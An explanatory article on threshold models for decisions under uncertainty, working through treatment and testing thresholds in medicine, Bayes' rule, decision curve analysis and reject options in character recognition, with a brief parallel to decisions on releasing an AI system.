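# Treatment, testing and abstention thresholds in medicine, machine classification and AI release decisions

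## Three choices under uncertainty and the terms needed to compare them

A threshold model is a rule for acting on an uncertain fact. It divides probabilities from 0 to 1 into zones and assigns an action to each. A decision-maker acts as if the fact were true when its probability is high, acts as if it were false when the probability is low, and gathers more evidence before choosing when it is in between. Physicians developed such models to decide whom to treat, and engineers separately developed them to decide when a machine that reads text should give no answer. The same approach can describe the decision whether to release an AI system.

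*How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a patient with a sore throat. An antibiotic helps if the cause is streptococcal bacteria, but brings only side effects and expense if it is a virus. The physician can prescribe the antibiotic at once, take a throat swab and decide based on the result, or send the patient home with neither. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* similarly describes general practitioners as judging a diagnosis to be out of the question, uncertain enough to investigate, or likely enough to treat without further investigation.

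How probable a disease must be before clinicians treat it depends on the disease and the drug. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (Jacobs, Keter and colleagues, 2023) gives two contrasting examples. Malaria kills quickly, so clinicians may treat it even when it is not very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that clinicians want to be nearly certain of cancer before prescribing it, so they would order more tests after seeing a suspicious spot on a lung.

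A machine that reads typed pages may scan a blurred mark that could be a Q or an O. It can label the mark Q, label it O, or pass the image to a person. Engineers call the third output a reject option, or abstention. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes such a machine as having two parts, a predictor that proposes a label and a rejector that determines whether the label is accepted. When the case goes to a particular reviewer, who may also be wrong, the usual term is deferral.

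In the last case, a developer can restrict, further evaluate or release a new AI system that may be dangerous. The three cases correspond as follows.

| | Patient | Blurred character | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain fact | Disease or no disease | Q or O | Dangerous or harmless |
| Act | Treat | Label it Q | Restrict |
| Gather evidence | Test | Pass it to a person | Evaluate further |
| Leave alone | Withhold treatment | Label it O | Release |
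| Missed case | A sick patient goes without the drug | A Q goes through as an O | A dangerous system reaches users |
| Needless intervention | A patient without the disease takes the drug | An O goes through as a Q | A harmless system stays out of reach |

In the character column, the choice of which letter counts as "act" is arbitrary, and the two mistakes may well be equally bad. In the other two columns, one mistake is usually worse than the other.

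The scheme also covers only ambiguity, one of two kinds of doubt that Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish. A case is ambiguous when the machine cannot determine which of its known classes fits, and novel when it is unlike anything in the training data. A mark halfway between Q and O is ambiguous and can be placed on a probability scale that runs from one letter to the other. A coffee stain doesn't belong anywhere on that scale, but a machine trained only on the two letters may still give one of them a high probability.

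### Probability, odds and the effect of a test result

The prior probability is the probability, before a test, that the patient has the disease, and the posterior probability is that probability updated on the test result. Either can be expressed as odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 0.1 to 0.9, or 1 to 9. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

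Two numbers describe an imperfect test with a positive and a negative result. Sensitivity is the probability of a positive result when the condition is present. Specificity is the probability of a negative result when it is absent. From these come the likelihood ratios, which measure how many times more probable a result is if the condition is present than if it is absent:

likelihood ratio of a positive result = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

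likelihood ratio of a negative result = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability on new evidence, is at its simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior probability of disease is the prior probability of disease times the probability of the result given disease, divided by the overall probability of the result. The posterior probability of no disease has the same form and divisor. Dividing the first by the second cancels the divisor and leaves the product of the two ratios above.

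Suppose the physician puts the chance of streptococcal infection at 10 percent, and the swab has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 percent each (both illustrative figures). A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The prior odds of infection are 1 to 9. A positive result raises the odds to 1/9 × 9 = 1, which is a probability of 50 percent. A negative result lowers them to 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, which is a probability of 1/82, or about 1.2 percent.

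Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such patients, 100 have the infection, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 900 without it, 90 also test positive. Half of the 180 positive results are therefore false, even though the test is right nine times in ten. Of the 820 negative results, 10 are missed infections, which is again 1.2 percent.

A highly sensitive test can still be nearly useless. In *Decision Theory in Medicine*, Albert (1978) considers a patient who, after the history and examination, has a 50 percent chance of active tuberculosis. He estimates that a tuberculin skin test is positive in 95 percent of people with active disease, but also in 80 percent of those without it. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and raises the probability of active disease from 50 percent to only 54 percent.

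With several results, one multiplies the odds by each likelihood ratio in turn. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (1991) uses the logarithms of the ratios, so that the evidence can be added. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the results are independent given the true state. Two tests that respond to the same inflammation partly repeat each other, so counting both in full exaggerates the evidence. Albert identifies this as a persistent fault in the diagnostic programs of his day, which treated every symptom as separate information and so tended to overstate the final probability.

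All three choices also depend on the prior. For a patient with a sore throat, the prior can be the share of similar patients in clinic records who turned out to have the infection. A physician's stated probabilities are calibrated if they match such frequencies, so that about one in ten of the patients to whom she gives a 10 percent chance of disease has it. A newly built AI system can't be compared with a long run of similar systems whose outcomes are known, so a probability that it is dangerous can only express someone's degree of belief. Albert calls this interpretation of probability popular but very controversial. He uses a separate category, decisions under ignorance, for choices where the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. The AI release decision may belong in this category, but the decisions about the patient and the blurred letter clearly do not.

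### Utility and expected utility

Deciding what to do depends on how much each possible outcome matters as well as how probable it is. Albert introduces utility, a number for how much a person values an outcome, with the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 50 percent. He assigns 1.0 to staying dry under the umbrella, 1.0 to walking without it on a dry day, 0.9 to carrying it on a dry day and 0 to getting wet. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.50. The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility.

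Utilities come, in principle, from choices between gambles. The best outcome is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. An outcome in between has a utility of 2/3 if a person would be equally happy to have it for certain or to take a two-thirds chance of the best outcome and a one-third chance of the worst. Albert compares the resulting scale to a temperature scale, whose zero point and degree size are conventions. The absolute level of a utility therefore has no meaning by itself, and decisions depend on differences between utilities.

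For treatment two differences matter. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the model that the physicians Pauker and Kassirer published in 1975. It has four outcomes, since the patient either has the disease or does not, and either gets the treatment or does not. With *p* for the probability of disease, the expected utilities are

treat: *p* × U(treated, disease) + (1 − *p*) × U(treated, no disease)

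withhold: *p* × U(untreated, disease) + (1 − *p*) × U(untreated, no disease)

The net benefit of treating someone who has the disease is B = U(treated, disease) − U(untreated, disease). The net harm of treating someone who doesn't have it is H = U(untreated, no disease) − U(treated, no disease). B is therefore also the harm of missing a case, and H is the harm of treating unnecessarily. Jacobs and colleagues ask clinicians to list only the harms of wrong decisions, because the harm of failing to treat already includes the lost benefit of treatment, and listing that benefit separately would count it twice.

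Suppose a missed infection carries a loss of 9 units and a needless antibiotic a loss of 1, so that B = 9 and H = 1. The test cost, *h*, is 0.05 in the same units and covers all losses from the swab itself: discomfort, risk, money and delay. After a positive swab, the probability of infection is 50 percent. Sending the patient home then has an expected loss of 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, and treating her has an expected loss of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so she should have the drug. After a negative swab, the expected loss is 0.012 × 9, or about 0.11, if she is sent home and about 0.99 if she is treated, so she should go home without it. The swab can be worth its test cost only because the two results lead to different actions.

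Nobody can observe utilities such as 9 or 1 in a clinic, and this is the weakest part of the method. Albert complains that analysts routinely choose the utilities themselves in published work because putting the gambles to each patient is impractical, and he doubts that pain, death and lost working days all fit on one scale. He also reports Kassirer's reply that people's valuations will often agree and that even a rough analysis improves considerably on informal clinical reasoning. This reply is persuasive for a sore throat, where most people would rank the outcomes alike, but less so where patients disagree about what they would give up for a longer life.

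### Where the two literatures began

The engineering work came first and grew out of office automation. The National Bureau of Standards' *Automatic Character Recognition* (1961), a survey by Mary Elizabeth Stevens, describes the market at the time. *Reader's Digest* was using an optical reader in production in 1955, and in 1956 the American Bankers Association recommended magnetic ink so that machines could read cheques. A subsidiary of the Burroughs Corporation showed the US Army a machine that could read typed pages if they were double-spaced and all in capitals. A clerk had to deal with any character that such a machine rejected, and the survey includes a table relating reject rates to economic break-even points.

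C. K. Chow, who worked at Burroughs, treated the reading of characters spoiled by poor printing or device noise as a problem in statistical decision theory in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957). The designer assigns a weight to the consequences of each decision in advance, and the best system is the one with the lowest expected loss. Chow also gave a second formulation without weights, in which the best system has the lowest error rate for a fixed share of rejected characters. VisionBib's *General Character Recognition Issues*, an annotated bibliography, credits the paper with introducing rejection into classification. Five years later the idea was ordinary enough for Highleyman (1962) to mention, in describing the parts of a recognition machine, that it may reject a pattern when its decision would be unreliable.

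Chow returned to the subject in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which derives a general relation between a system's error rate and its reject rate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes what engineers now call Chow's rule, which is to reject a case when the maximum posterior probability (the probability of the most likely label) falls below a given threshold.

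Medicine took its decision theory from economics. In Albert's account, von Neumann and Morgenstern combined probability and value in a single theory of choice in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in the 1940s, and Ledley and Lusted first applied it to clinical problems in 1959. In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer asked at what probability of disease a physician should treat when she has no further test to order. Their second paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added a test and two thresholds. The physician should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one.

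The two settings shaped the theories. Chow could pose the whole problem in terms of error and reject rates, because the owner of a machine that reads thousands of characters a day can count both. Pauker and Kassirer considered one physician and one patient, for whom a rate is at most a guide to the probability, so they had to base their argument on benefits and harms. There was also less evidence at first that their approach worked. Albert, writing between their two papers, found very little data on whether decision analysis led to better outcomes for patients. One study found that it improved decisions, measured against utilities stated beforehand, but did not show that the patients fared better.

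## The treatment threshold when no test is available

In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer proposed a treatment threshold for a physician who has no further test to order. She should treat if the probability of disease is above the threshold and withhold treatment if it is below.

### Deriving the threshold

At the threshold the two actions are equally good, so their expected utilities are equal:

*p* × U(treated, disease) + (1 − *p*) × U(treated, no disease) = *p* × U(untreated, disease) + (1 − *p*) × U(untreated, no disease)

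Collecting the terms for disease on the left and those for no disease on the right gives

*p* × [U(treated, disease) − U(untreated, disease)] = (1 − *p*) × [U(untreated, no disease) − U(treated, no disease)]

The left bracket is the net benefit B and the right bracket is the net harm H. So *p* × B = (1 − *p*) × H, and the odds of disease at the threshold are H/B. Converting odds to a probability gives

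treatment threshold = H / (H + B) = 1 / (1 + B/H)

The result holds when B and H are both positive. If the drug did not harm people without the disease, the physician could give it to everyone, and if it did not help people with the disease, she should give it to no one.

For the sore throat, B = 9 and H = 1, so the threshold is 1/10, or 10 percent. Of 1,000 patients with a 10 percent chance of streptococcal infection, 100 have it and gain 9 units each from the antibiotic, while the other 900 lose 1 unit each, so the total gain equals the total loss. At a probability *p*, the average net gain from treating is 10*p* − 1 units per patient. This is 5 units at 60 percent but only 0.2 at 12 percent, so misjudging a case close to the threshold does little harm on average.

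The threshold for treating tuberculosis is much lower. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale (2017), in *Rational decision making in medicine*, cite an estimate by Basinga and colleagues that treating a patient with suspected tuberculosis has a benefit about 36 times its harm, counting illness and death. This puts the threshold at 1/37, or about 2.7 percent. Of 1,000 patients at that probability, 27 have tuberculosis and 973 would take drugs they don't need. Djulbegovic and colleagues doubt that treating at such a low probability is rational, and argue that expected utility theory inherently leads to overtreatment.

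The head count alone does not prove their point, because the formula already counts a loss of 1 unit for each of the 973, and the gains of 36 units for each of the other 27 patients offset those losses. The objection is stronger if H leaves something out, and a ratio based on illness and death leaves out money. Suppose the price of the drugs adds a loss of 2 units for everyone who takes them. H rises from 1 to 3, B falls from 36 to 34, and the threshold becomes 3/37, or about 8 percent. Clinicians wait for higher probabilities than that before they treat suspected tuberculosis.

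### What drops out of the formula

The threshold depends only on two differences between the four utilities, B and H. Suppose that, on a scale of 100, a person without the disease scores 100 without the drug and 99 with it, and a person with the disease scores 95 with the drug and 86 without. Then B = 9, H = 1 and the threshold is 10 percent. If a far worse disease left patients at 40 with the drug and 31 without, B would still be 9 and the threshold still 10 percent. The severity of a disease affects the threshold only through how much the treatment changes the outcome. For a fatal disease that no drug can slow, B is zero at best, and no probability short of certainty could justify a toxic treatment.

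The threshold also doesn't depend on the units used to measure the stakes. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) derives the same threshold by comparing the expected profit from treating with the expected loss, and notes that the threshold and the ratio of loss to profit determine each other. A physician therefore only has to judge how many needless prescriptions are as bad as one missed infection, without putting an absolute value on either. Stakes of 90 and 10 give the same threshold as stakes of 9 and 1, although their absolute size matters again once she can pay for a test.

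The threshold is 50 percent when the ratio B/H is 1, 20 percent when it is 4, and 1 percent when it is 99. Doubling the ratio from 1 to 2 lowers the threshold by almost 17 percentage points, but doubling it from 36 to 72 lowers it by little more than 1. A crude estimate of the ratio is therefore often good enough for a treatment with a very favourable ratio.

The threshold does not depend on the prevalence of the disease either. A physician in a clinic where streptococcal infections are common should start from a higher probability for each patient but compare it with the same 10 percent threshold.

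### Two states, two actions and fixed utilities

Real decisions often involve more than two actions. Suppose the physician also has a milder antibiotic, with a benefit of 5 and a harm of 0.2. If it were the only drug available, its threshold would be 0.2/5.2, or about 3.8 percent. The stronger drug becomes the better choice only above 16.7 percent, the probability at which its expected net benefit, 10*p* − 1, equals the milder drug's, 5.2*p* − 0.2. The stronger drug's original threshold of 10 percent no longer matters, because at that probability the milder drug is better than either the stronger one or no treatment. The same method still works, but each pair of actions needs its own comparison. *Two Dimension Threshold Model for Medical Decision Making* explores a choice among several treatments, adding the patient's utility for current health as a second dimension. *The continuous net benefit*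 (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) considers a continuum of decisions.

The restriction to two states is harder to remove. If a sore throat could be caused by streptococcus, a virus or an abscess, a single probability no longer describes the patient, and the physician needs a utility for each action in each state. Severity raises a similar problem, because B can stand for an average over mild and severe infections only if the mix is the same at every probability. The sickest patients tend to have the clearest symptoms, so B often rises with *p*. A physician who uses the overall average will then overstate the benefit for doubtful cases and set the threshold too low for them.

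*Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017), by Felder and Mayrhofer, criticises the classic threshold for covering only the risk of a wrong diagnosis, and adds the risk that the treatment does not work. Under expected utility, the simplest way to include this second risk is to average B over success and failure. If the antibiotic's average benefit were 4.5 rather than 9, the threshold would be 1/5.5, or about 18 percent. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that expected utility theory gives identical results however the treatment effect is modelled, but regret theory does not.

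The analysis above assumes that the utilities do not depend on the probability of disease. *The threshold model revisited* challenges that assumption for a large class of treatments.

### The double-counting objection

Many treatments aim to prevent an event in someone already at risk. A patient who has had a venous thromboembolism, a blood clot in the deep veins or the lungs, may take an anticoagulant for years to avoid another. If the physician defines the disease as the next clot, *p* is the chance of that clot. If she also uses the rate of further clots to measure how badly untreated patients fare, the same chance enters the utilities. Djulbegovic and colleagues call this double counting. The utilities then change whenever *p* does, so the classic derivation no longer applies.

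Their remedy is to treat the predisposition as the disease. A patient who has had one clot certainly has it, so *p* = 1, and the uncertain quantity is M, the risk of another clot without treatment. Let *t* be the harm of the drug and RRR its relative risk reduction, the fraction of clots that it prevents. Everyone who takes the drug bears the harm, so H = *t* and B = RRR × M − *t*. The classic threshold becomes

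probability of disease above which to treat = *t* / (RRR × M)

With *p* set to 1, the physician should treat when RRR × M exceeds *t*, which gives a threshold for the outcome instead:

risk of the event above which to treat = *t* / RRR

Djulbegovic and colleagues apply both formulas to a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban in patients with confirmed clots who had already completed 6 or 12 months of treatment. Over the next 6 to 12 months, clots recurred in 42 of 594 patients on placebo (7.1 percent) and 8 of 602 on rivaroxaban (1.3 percent), a relative reduction of 81.2 percent. Djulbegovic and colleagues put the added risk of major bleeding at 4.8 percent and at first assume that a bleed is as bad as a clot. The classic formula gives 0.048/(0.812 × 0.071), or 83 percent, which they call implausibly high. The new formula gives 0.048/0.812, or 5.9 percent.

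The 83 percent threshold applies to the probability that the patient has the predisposition, and the 5.9 percent threshold to the probability of recurrence. For a patient who certainly has the predisposition, 100 percent exceeds 83 percent and 7.1 percent exceeds 5.9 percent, so both formulas favour the drug. Comparing the 7.1 percent risk of recurrence with the 83 percent threshold would wrongly lead the physician to withhold it. The paper also suggests that practice may depart from theory because the outcome threshold can never exceed the classic one. But this is only because the outcome threshold equals the classic one multiplied by M, and it does not mean that physicians should treat more readily.

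The reformulation does make it easy to include what patients care about. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite evidence that most patients consider a bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4 percent. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, and their threshold is 0.3 percent. The paper claims that the resulting range, 0.3 to 5.9 percent, encompasses the levels in practice guidelines, but only the lowest of those levels falls within it. Guidelines class a recurrence risk of 3 percent or less as low, 15 percent as intermediate and more than 30 percent as high. These are also risks over five years, a much longer period than the trial covered.

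A simpler example, from *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019), leads to the same formula. A drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1 percent of patients. It is worth taking only if the patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10 percent, because at 10 percent the drug lowers that risk by 1 percentage point, which only offsets the risk of the side effect. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5 percent.

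### Decision curves and net benefit

The threshold formula can also be used to infer how a person weighs the two possible errors from the threshold they choose. If a man would accept a biopsy, the removal of tissue for examination, at a 10 percent risk of cancer but not at a lower one, his threshold odds are 1 to 9, so he is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin used this idea to build a method for judging whether doctors would do more good than harm by using a prediction model, which the usual measures of accuracy, such as sensitivity and specificity, don't show.

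Suppose doctors use a model on *n* patients and treat those whose predicted risk reaches the threshold probability *p*ₜ. Each true positive, a treated patient with the disease, gains B. Each false positive, a treated patient without it, loses H. Dividing the total by *n* and by B removes the units, and H/B is the odds at the threshold:

net benefit = true positives/*n* − (false positives/*n*) × *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ)

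The last factor is an exchange rate. It converts needless treatments into the number of detected cases that would just make up for them.

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives an example with the same 9-to-1 ratio as the sore throat. Of 100 men with raised levels of prostate specific antigen, a blood protein, 25 have high-grade prostate cancer. A new marker is positive in 72 of the 100 men, 22 with the cancer and 50 without. Doctors could biopsy all the men or only those with a positive marker. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one cancer accepts up to nine needless biopsies for each cancer found, so the exchange rate is 1/9. Biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 25% − 75% × 1/9 = 16.7%, and biopsying only the men with a positive marker has a net benefit of 22% − 50% × 1/9 = 16.4%.

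Following the marker spares 25 men a needless biopsy, worth 25 units, but misses 3 cancers, which cost 27. The balance changes with the threshold:

| Threshold | Exchange rate | Net benefit of biopsying all | Net benefit of following the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1/19 | 21.1% | 19.4% |
| 10% | 1/9 | 16.7% | 16.4% |
| 20% | 1/4 | 6.3% | 9.5% |

A decision curve plots the net benefit of each strategy over a range of thresholds. Biopsying no one has a net benefit of zero at every threshold. Here the lines for the other two strategies cross at about 11 percent, so the marker helps only doctors and patients who give more weight to avoiding needless biopsies than the 9-to-1 ratio implies.

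Researchers should choose the range of thresholds before looking at the decision curve. Picking whichever threshold makes a model look best is a frequent and fundamental misunderstanding, according to the 2019 guide by Vickers and colleagues. In the 2016 paper, a urologist justifies a range of 5 to 20 percent for high-grade prostate cancer, because about 5 percent of 70-year-olds have such a cancer and nobody biopsies them all, while few patients would refuse a biopsy at a risk above 20 percent. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) suggests 10 to 40 percent for prostate cancer in general. The higher range makes sense if the wider definition includes many tumours that do not need treatment, which lowers the average benefit of finding one.

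Net benefit also depends on the accuracy of the predicted probabilities. Dividing every prediction by ten would leave the patients in the same order, so a measure based on ranking would not change. But a man with a 40 percent risk would hear that it was 4 percent and decline the biopsy.

The size of a difference in net benefit is harder to interpret than its sign. Rousson and Zumbrunn object that the formula counts only the patients who receive treatment. Counting the untreated instead, in units of true negatives, changes the size of the difference but never which strategy is better. At the 10 percent threshold, the marker is worse by 0.2 percentage points on the usual measure, which is expressed in cancers found. The same loss is 2 points on their measure, which is expressed in biopsies avoided.

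The figures so far leave out the burden of measuring the marker. The 2016 paper by Vickers and colleagues estimates a test's burden from the number of tests a doctor would order to find one cancer if the test were perfect. If a doctor would order 30 scans, each scan has a harm of 1/30, or 3.3 percent, which the analyst subtracts from the net benefit. At the 20 percent threshold, a burden of that size would lower the marker's net benefit from 9.5 to 6.2 percent, just below the figure for biopsying everyone.

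## The two thresholds that bound testing

When a physician can order a test, she needs more than the treatment threshold to decide what to do. A swab may be better than an immediate prescription for a patient slightly above that threshold, and better than doing nothing for a patient slightly below it. The test is worth ordering only between two bounds. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer call the lower bound the testing threshold and the upper one the test-treatment threshold.

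### Deriving the bounds

Let sending the patient home without a swab count as zero. With *p* for the probability of disease, treating at once is worth

*p* × B − (1 − *p*) × H

Testing means treating only the patients with a positive result. With Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, a patient has a true positive result with probability *p* × Se and a false positive with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − Sp). Everyone who takes the test bears its cost *h*, whatever the result. Testing is therefore worth

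*p* × Se × B − (1 − *p*) × (1 − Sp) × H − *h*

At the testing threshold this equals zero, the value of withholding treatment. Collecting the terms in *p* gives

testing threshold = [(1 − Sp) × H + *h*] / [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × B]

The upper bound comes from comparing testing with treating everyone. Testing spares the true negatives a needless drug, but it leaves the false negatives untreated and adds the test cost. The gain and the losses balance when

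(1 − *p*) × Sp × H = *p* × (1 − Se) × B + *h*

and solving for *p* gives

test-treatment threshold = [Sp × H − *h*] / [Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B]

For the sore throat, B = 9, H = 1, *h* = 0.05, and the swab's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. The testing threshold is 0.15/8.2, or 1.8 percent, and the test-treatment threshold is 0.85/1.8, or 47 percent. The treatment threshold of 10 percent lies between them, much closer to the testing threshold.

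Counting patients confirms both figures. Of 1,000 patients at the lower bound, about 18 have the infection. The swab finds 90% of them, a gain of 148 units, but 98 needless prescriptions lose 98 units and the swabs themselves lose 50, so the net gain is zero. Of 1,000 patients at the upper bound, 472 have the infection and 528 do not. Compared with treating them all, testing avoids 475 needless prescriptions, a gain of 475 units. It also misses 47 infections, which loses 425 units, and the swabs lose another 50, so the net gain is again zero.

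A less accurate test has a much smaller zone. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the testing threshold would be 0.45/5.8, or 7.8 percent, and the test-treatment threshold would be 0.55/4.2, or 13 percent. The physician should then use the swab only when she is nearly undecided between treating and not treating.

Half of this calculation predates the 1980 paper by nearly a century. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) points out that Peirce used the expression for the value of testing, without the test cost, in 1884 to calculate the average profit from forecasting tornadoes. He did not consider places where tornadoes are so likely that people would take precautions without a forecast, so his analysis has no counterpart to the upper bound.

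### When there is no middle zone

No patient should have a test that costs too much or provides too little information. The advantage of testing is greatest exactly at the treatment threshold, so a test that is not worth doing there is not worth doing at any other probability of disease. Below the threshold, the alternative to testing is to withhold treatment, and the advantage of testing grows as disease becomes more probable. Above it, the alternative is to treat, and the advantage shrinks.

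At the treatment threshold, *p* × B and (1 − *p*) × H are equal, and both equal BH/(B + H). Substituting this into the expression for testing gives a value of (Se + Sp − 1) × BH/(B + H) − *h*. A middle zone exists only if this is positive:

*h* < (Se + Sp − 1) × BH / (B + H)

The factor Se + Sp − 1, called the Youden index, is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one no better than a coin toss. For the sore throat, BH/(B + H) is 0.9, so the limit on the test cost is 0.72 for the good swab and 0.18 for the poor one.

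The two formulas still produce numbers when the condition fails. If the poor swab cost 0.2, they would give a testing threshold of 10.3 percent and a test-treatment threshold of 9.5 percent. The lower bound would then be above the upper one, so the physician should skip the swab and use the single threshold of 10 percent.

The limit cannot exceed H, because B/(B + H) and the Youden index are at most 1. A test that harms patients as much as a needless course of treatment is therefore never worth doing, however serious the disease. If the benefit of treating the infection rose from 9 to 99 units, the limit for the good swab would rise only from 0.72 to 0.79. The limit is low when a treatment is safe, because treating everyone without testing then does little harm.

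*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter published by the National Academies, describes a case where the testing zone can disappear. The definitive test for a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs, is an X-ray taken after an injection of contrast dye, and some patients are allergic to the dye. Many physicians say they would give such a patient anticoagulants when the probability of an embolism is only 5 to 10 percent. In the model, the allergy raises *h* above the limit, leaving only the treatment threshold. If the test is perfect, a treatment threshold of 5 to 10 percent puts that limit at 90 to 95 percent of the harm of needless anticoagulants.

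### What moves each bound

The table changes one feature of the sore throat example at a time. The first row is the original case.

| Change | Testing threshold | Treatment threshold | Test-treatment threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 10% | 47% |
| Test cost 0 | 1.2% | 10% | 50% |
| Test cost 0.5 | 7.3% | 10% | 22% |
| Sensitivity 0.99 | 1.7% | 10% | 86% |
| Specificity 0.99 | 0.7% | 10% | 50% |
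| Benefit B = 1 | 15% | 50% | 85% |
| Benefit B = 36 | 0.5% | 2.7% | 19% |

A higher test cost moves both bounds towards the treatment threshold, and they meet there when the cost reaches 0.72. Greater accuracy moves them apart, with sensitivity mostly affecting the upper bound and specificity the lower. Near the upper bound many patients have the disease, so the test's main fault is the infections it misses. A sensitivity of 0.99 removes nine-tenths of those, which lets a physician test more of the likely cases she would otherwise treat on suspicion alone. Near the lower bound almost nobody has the disease, so false positives matter more, and a more specific test makes it worthwhile to investigate more of the unlikely cases.

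Raising B/H moves the whole testing zone to lower probabilities. A patient with a 30 percent chance of infection should have the swab if B = 9. If B = 36, the ratio that one estimate gave for tuberculosis, she should have the drug at once, because the swab's one-in-ten chance of missing an infection outweighs the needless prescriptions it would prevent.

Raising B and H by the same factor leaves the treatment threshold unchanged but widens the middle zone, because the test cost becomes smaller relative to B and H. With B = 90, H = 10 and a test cost of 0.05, the zone runs from 1.3 to 49.7 percent, almost as wide as for a free test.

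A patient's probability of disease determines which zone she is in but doesn't change either threshold. The same test can therefore be worthwhile in one clinic or month and pointless in another. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study in rural Burkina Faso, calculates both thresholds for a rapid malaria test from the test's cost and accuracy and the burdens of disease and treatment. It then compares them with the probability of malaria in feverish patients by age group and season, and advises against the test wherever that probability is outside the thresholds.

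Physicians also have to choose between tests. Suppose a laboratory could offer a perfect test for streptococcus at a cost of 0.3, six times that of the swab. Its testing zone would run from 3.3 to 70 percent. It would find the tenth of infections that the swab misses, which matters more as infection becomes more likely. The two tests are equally good at about 19 percent, so the physician should use the swab from 1.8 to 19 percent, use the laboratory test from 19 to 70 percent, and treat without testing above that. Böttcher and Felder give the general formula for the probability at which any two tests are equally good.

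### The same bounds from Bayes' rule

When the test is free, the bounds also follow from Bayes' rule, without comparing expected utilities again. With *h* = 0, the odds of disease at each bound are

odds at the testing threshold = (H/B) / likelihood ratio of a positive result

odds at the test-treatment threshold = (H/B) / likelihood ratio of a negative result

The odds of disease at the treatment threshold are H/B. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) explain in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* that a positive result raises the probability of disease from the testing threshold exactly to the treatment threshold, and a negative result lowers it from the test-treatment threshold exactly to the treatment threshold. Below the testing threshold or above the test-treatment threshold, neither result would change what the physician does.

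For the sore throat, the odds at the treatment threshold are 1/9 and the swab's likelihood ratios are 9 and 1/9. The lower bound therefore has odds of 1/81 (a probability of 1.2 percent), and the upper bound has odds of 1 (50 percent). The zone looks lopsided in probability, but in odds each bound is a factor of 9 from the treatment threshold. UCSF's *Dichotomous tests* (2018), a textbook chapter, shows this with a slide rule marked in logarithms of the odds. Each likelihood ratio is an arrow of fixed length. When the tips of both arrows are on the treatment threshold, their tails mark the two bounds.

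De Rooij and colleagues report bounds of this kind for Xpert MTB/RIF, a rapid genetic test for tuberculosis, in hospital patients with HIV. The treatment thresholds come from doctors' choices in hypothetical cases. For a stable patient, the treatment threshold is 79.6 percent and the middle zone runs from 8.2 to 97 percent. For an unstable patient, who might not survive a missed diagnosis, the treatment threshold is 3.4 percent and the zone runs from 0.08 to 23 percent. The figures imply that, for both patients, a positive result multiplies the odds of tuberculosis by about 44 and a negative result multiplies them by about 0.12. At a 50 percent chance of tuberculosis, the stable patient should have the test and the unstable patient should start treatment without testing.

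Bayes' rule shows whether a test result could move a patient's probability of disease across the treatment threshold. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* recommends testing only if it could. When the test has a cost, this condition is necessary but not sufficient. For example, a positive swab would raise a patient's probability of streptococcal infection from 1.5 percent to 12 percent, which is above the treatment threshold. But swabbing 1,000 such patients would cost 50 units and bring a net gain of only 23 units from better treatment. De Rooij and colleagues make the same exception for invasive tests and for clinics with few resources. They say it typically applies to patients whose probability of disease is barely above the test threshold, for whom the physician can wait and see.

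### A test that cannot change the action

*The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives an example of a patient above the upper bound. A man has typical angina, chest pain closely linked to exertion, and a 90 percent chance of coronary artery disease. His physician considers an exercise test, which records the heart's electrical activity during exercise. The result is abnormal in about 70 percent of patients with the disease and about 15 percent of those without it.

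The likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.15 = 4.67 for an abnormal result and 0.30/0.85 = 0.35 for a normal one. The man's prior odds are 9. An abnormal result raises them to 42, a probability of 98 percent, and a normal result lowers them to about 3.2, a probability of 76 percent. Most physicians would start medical treatment at a probability well below 76 percent, so they would treat him after either result. The test could affect this decision only if the physician's treatment threshold were above 76 percent, which would require needless treatment to be more than three times as bad as a missed case.

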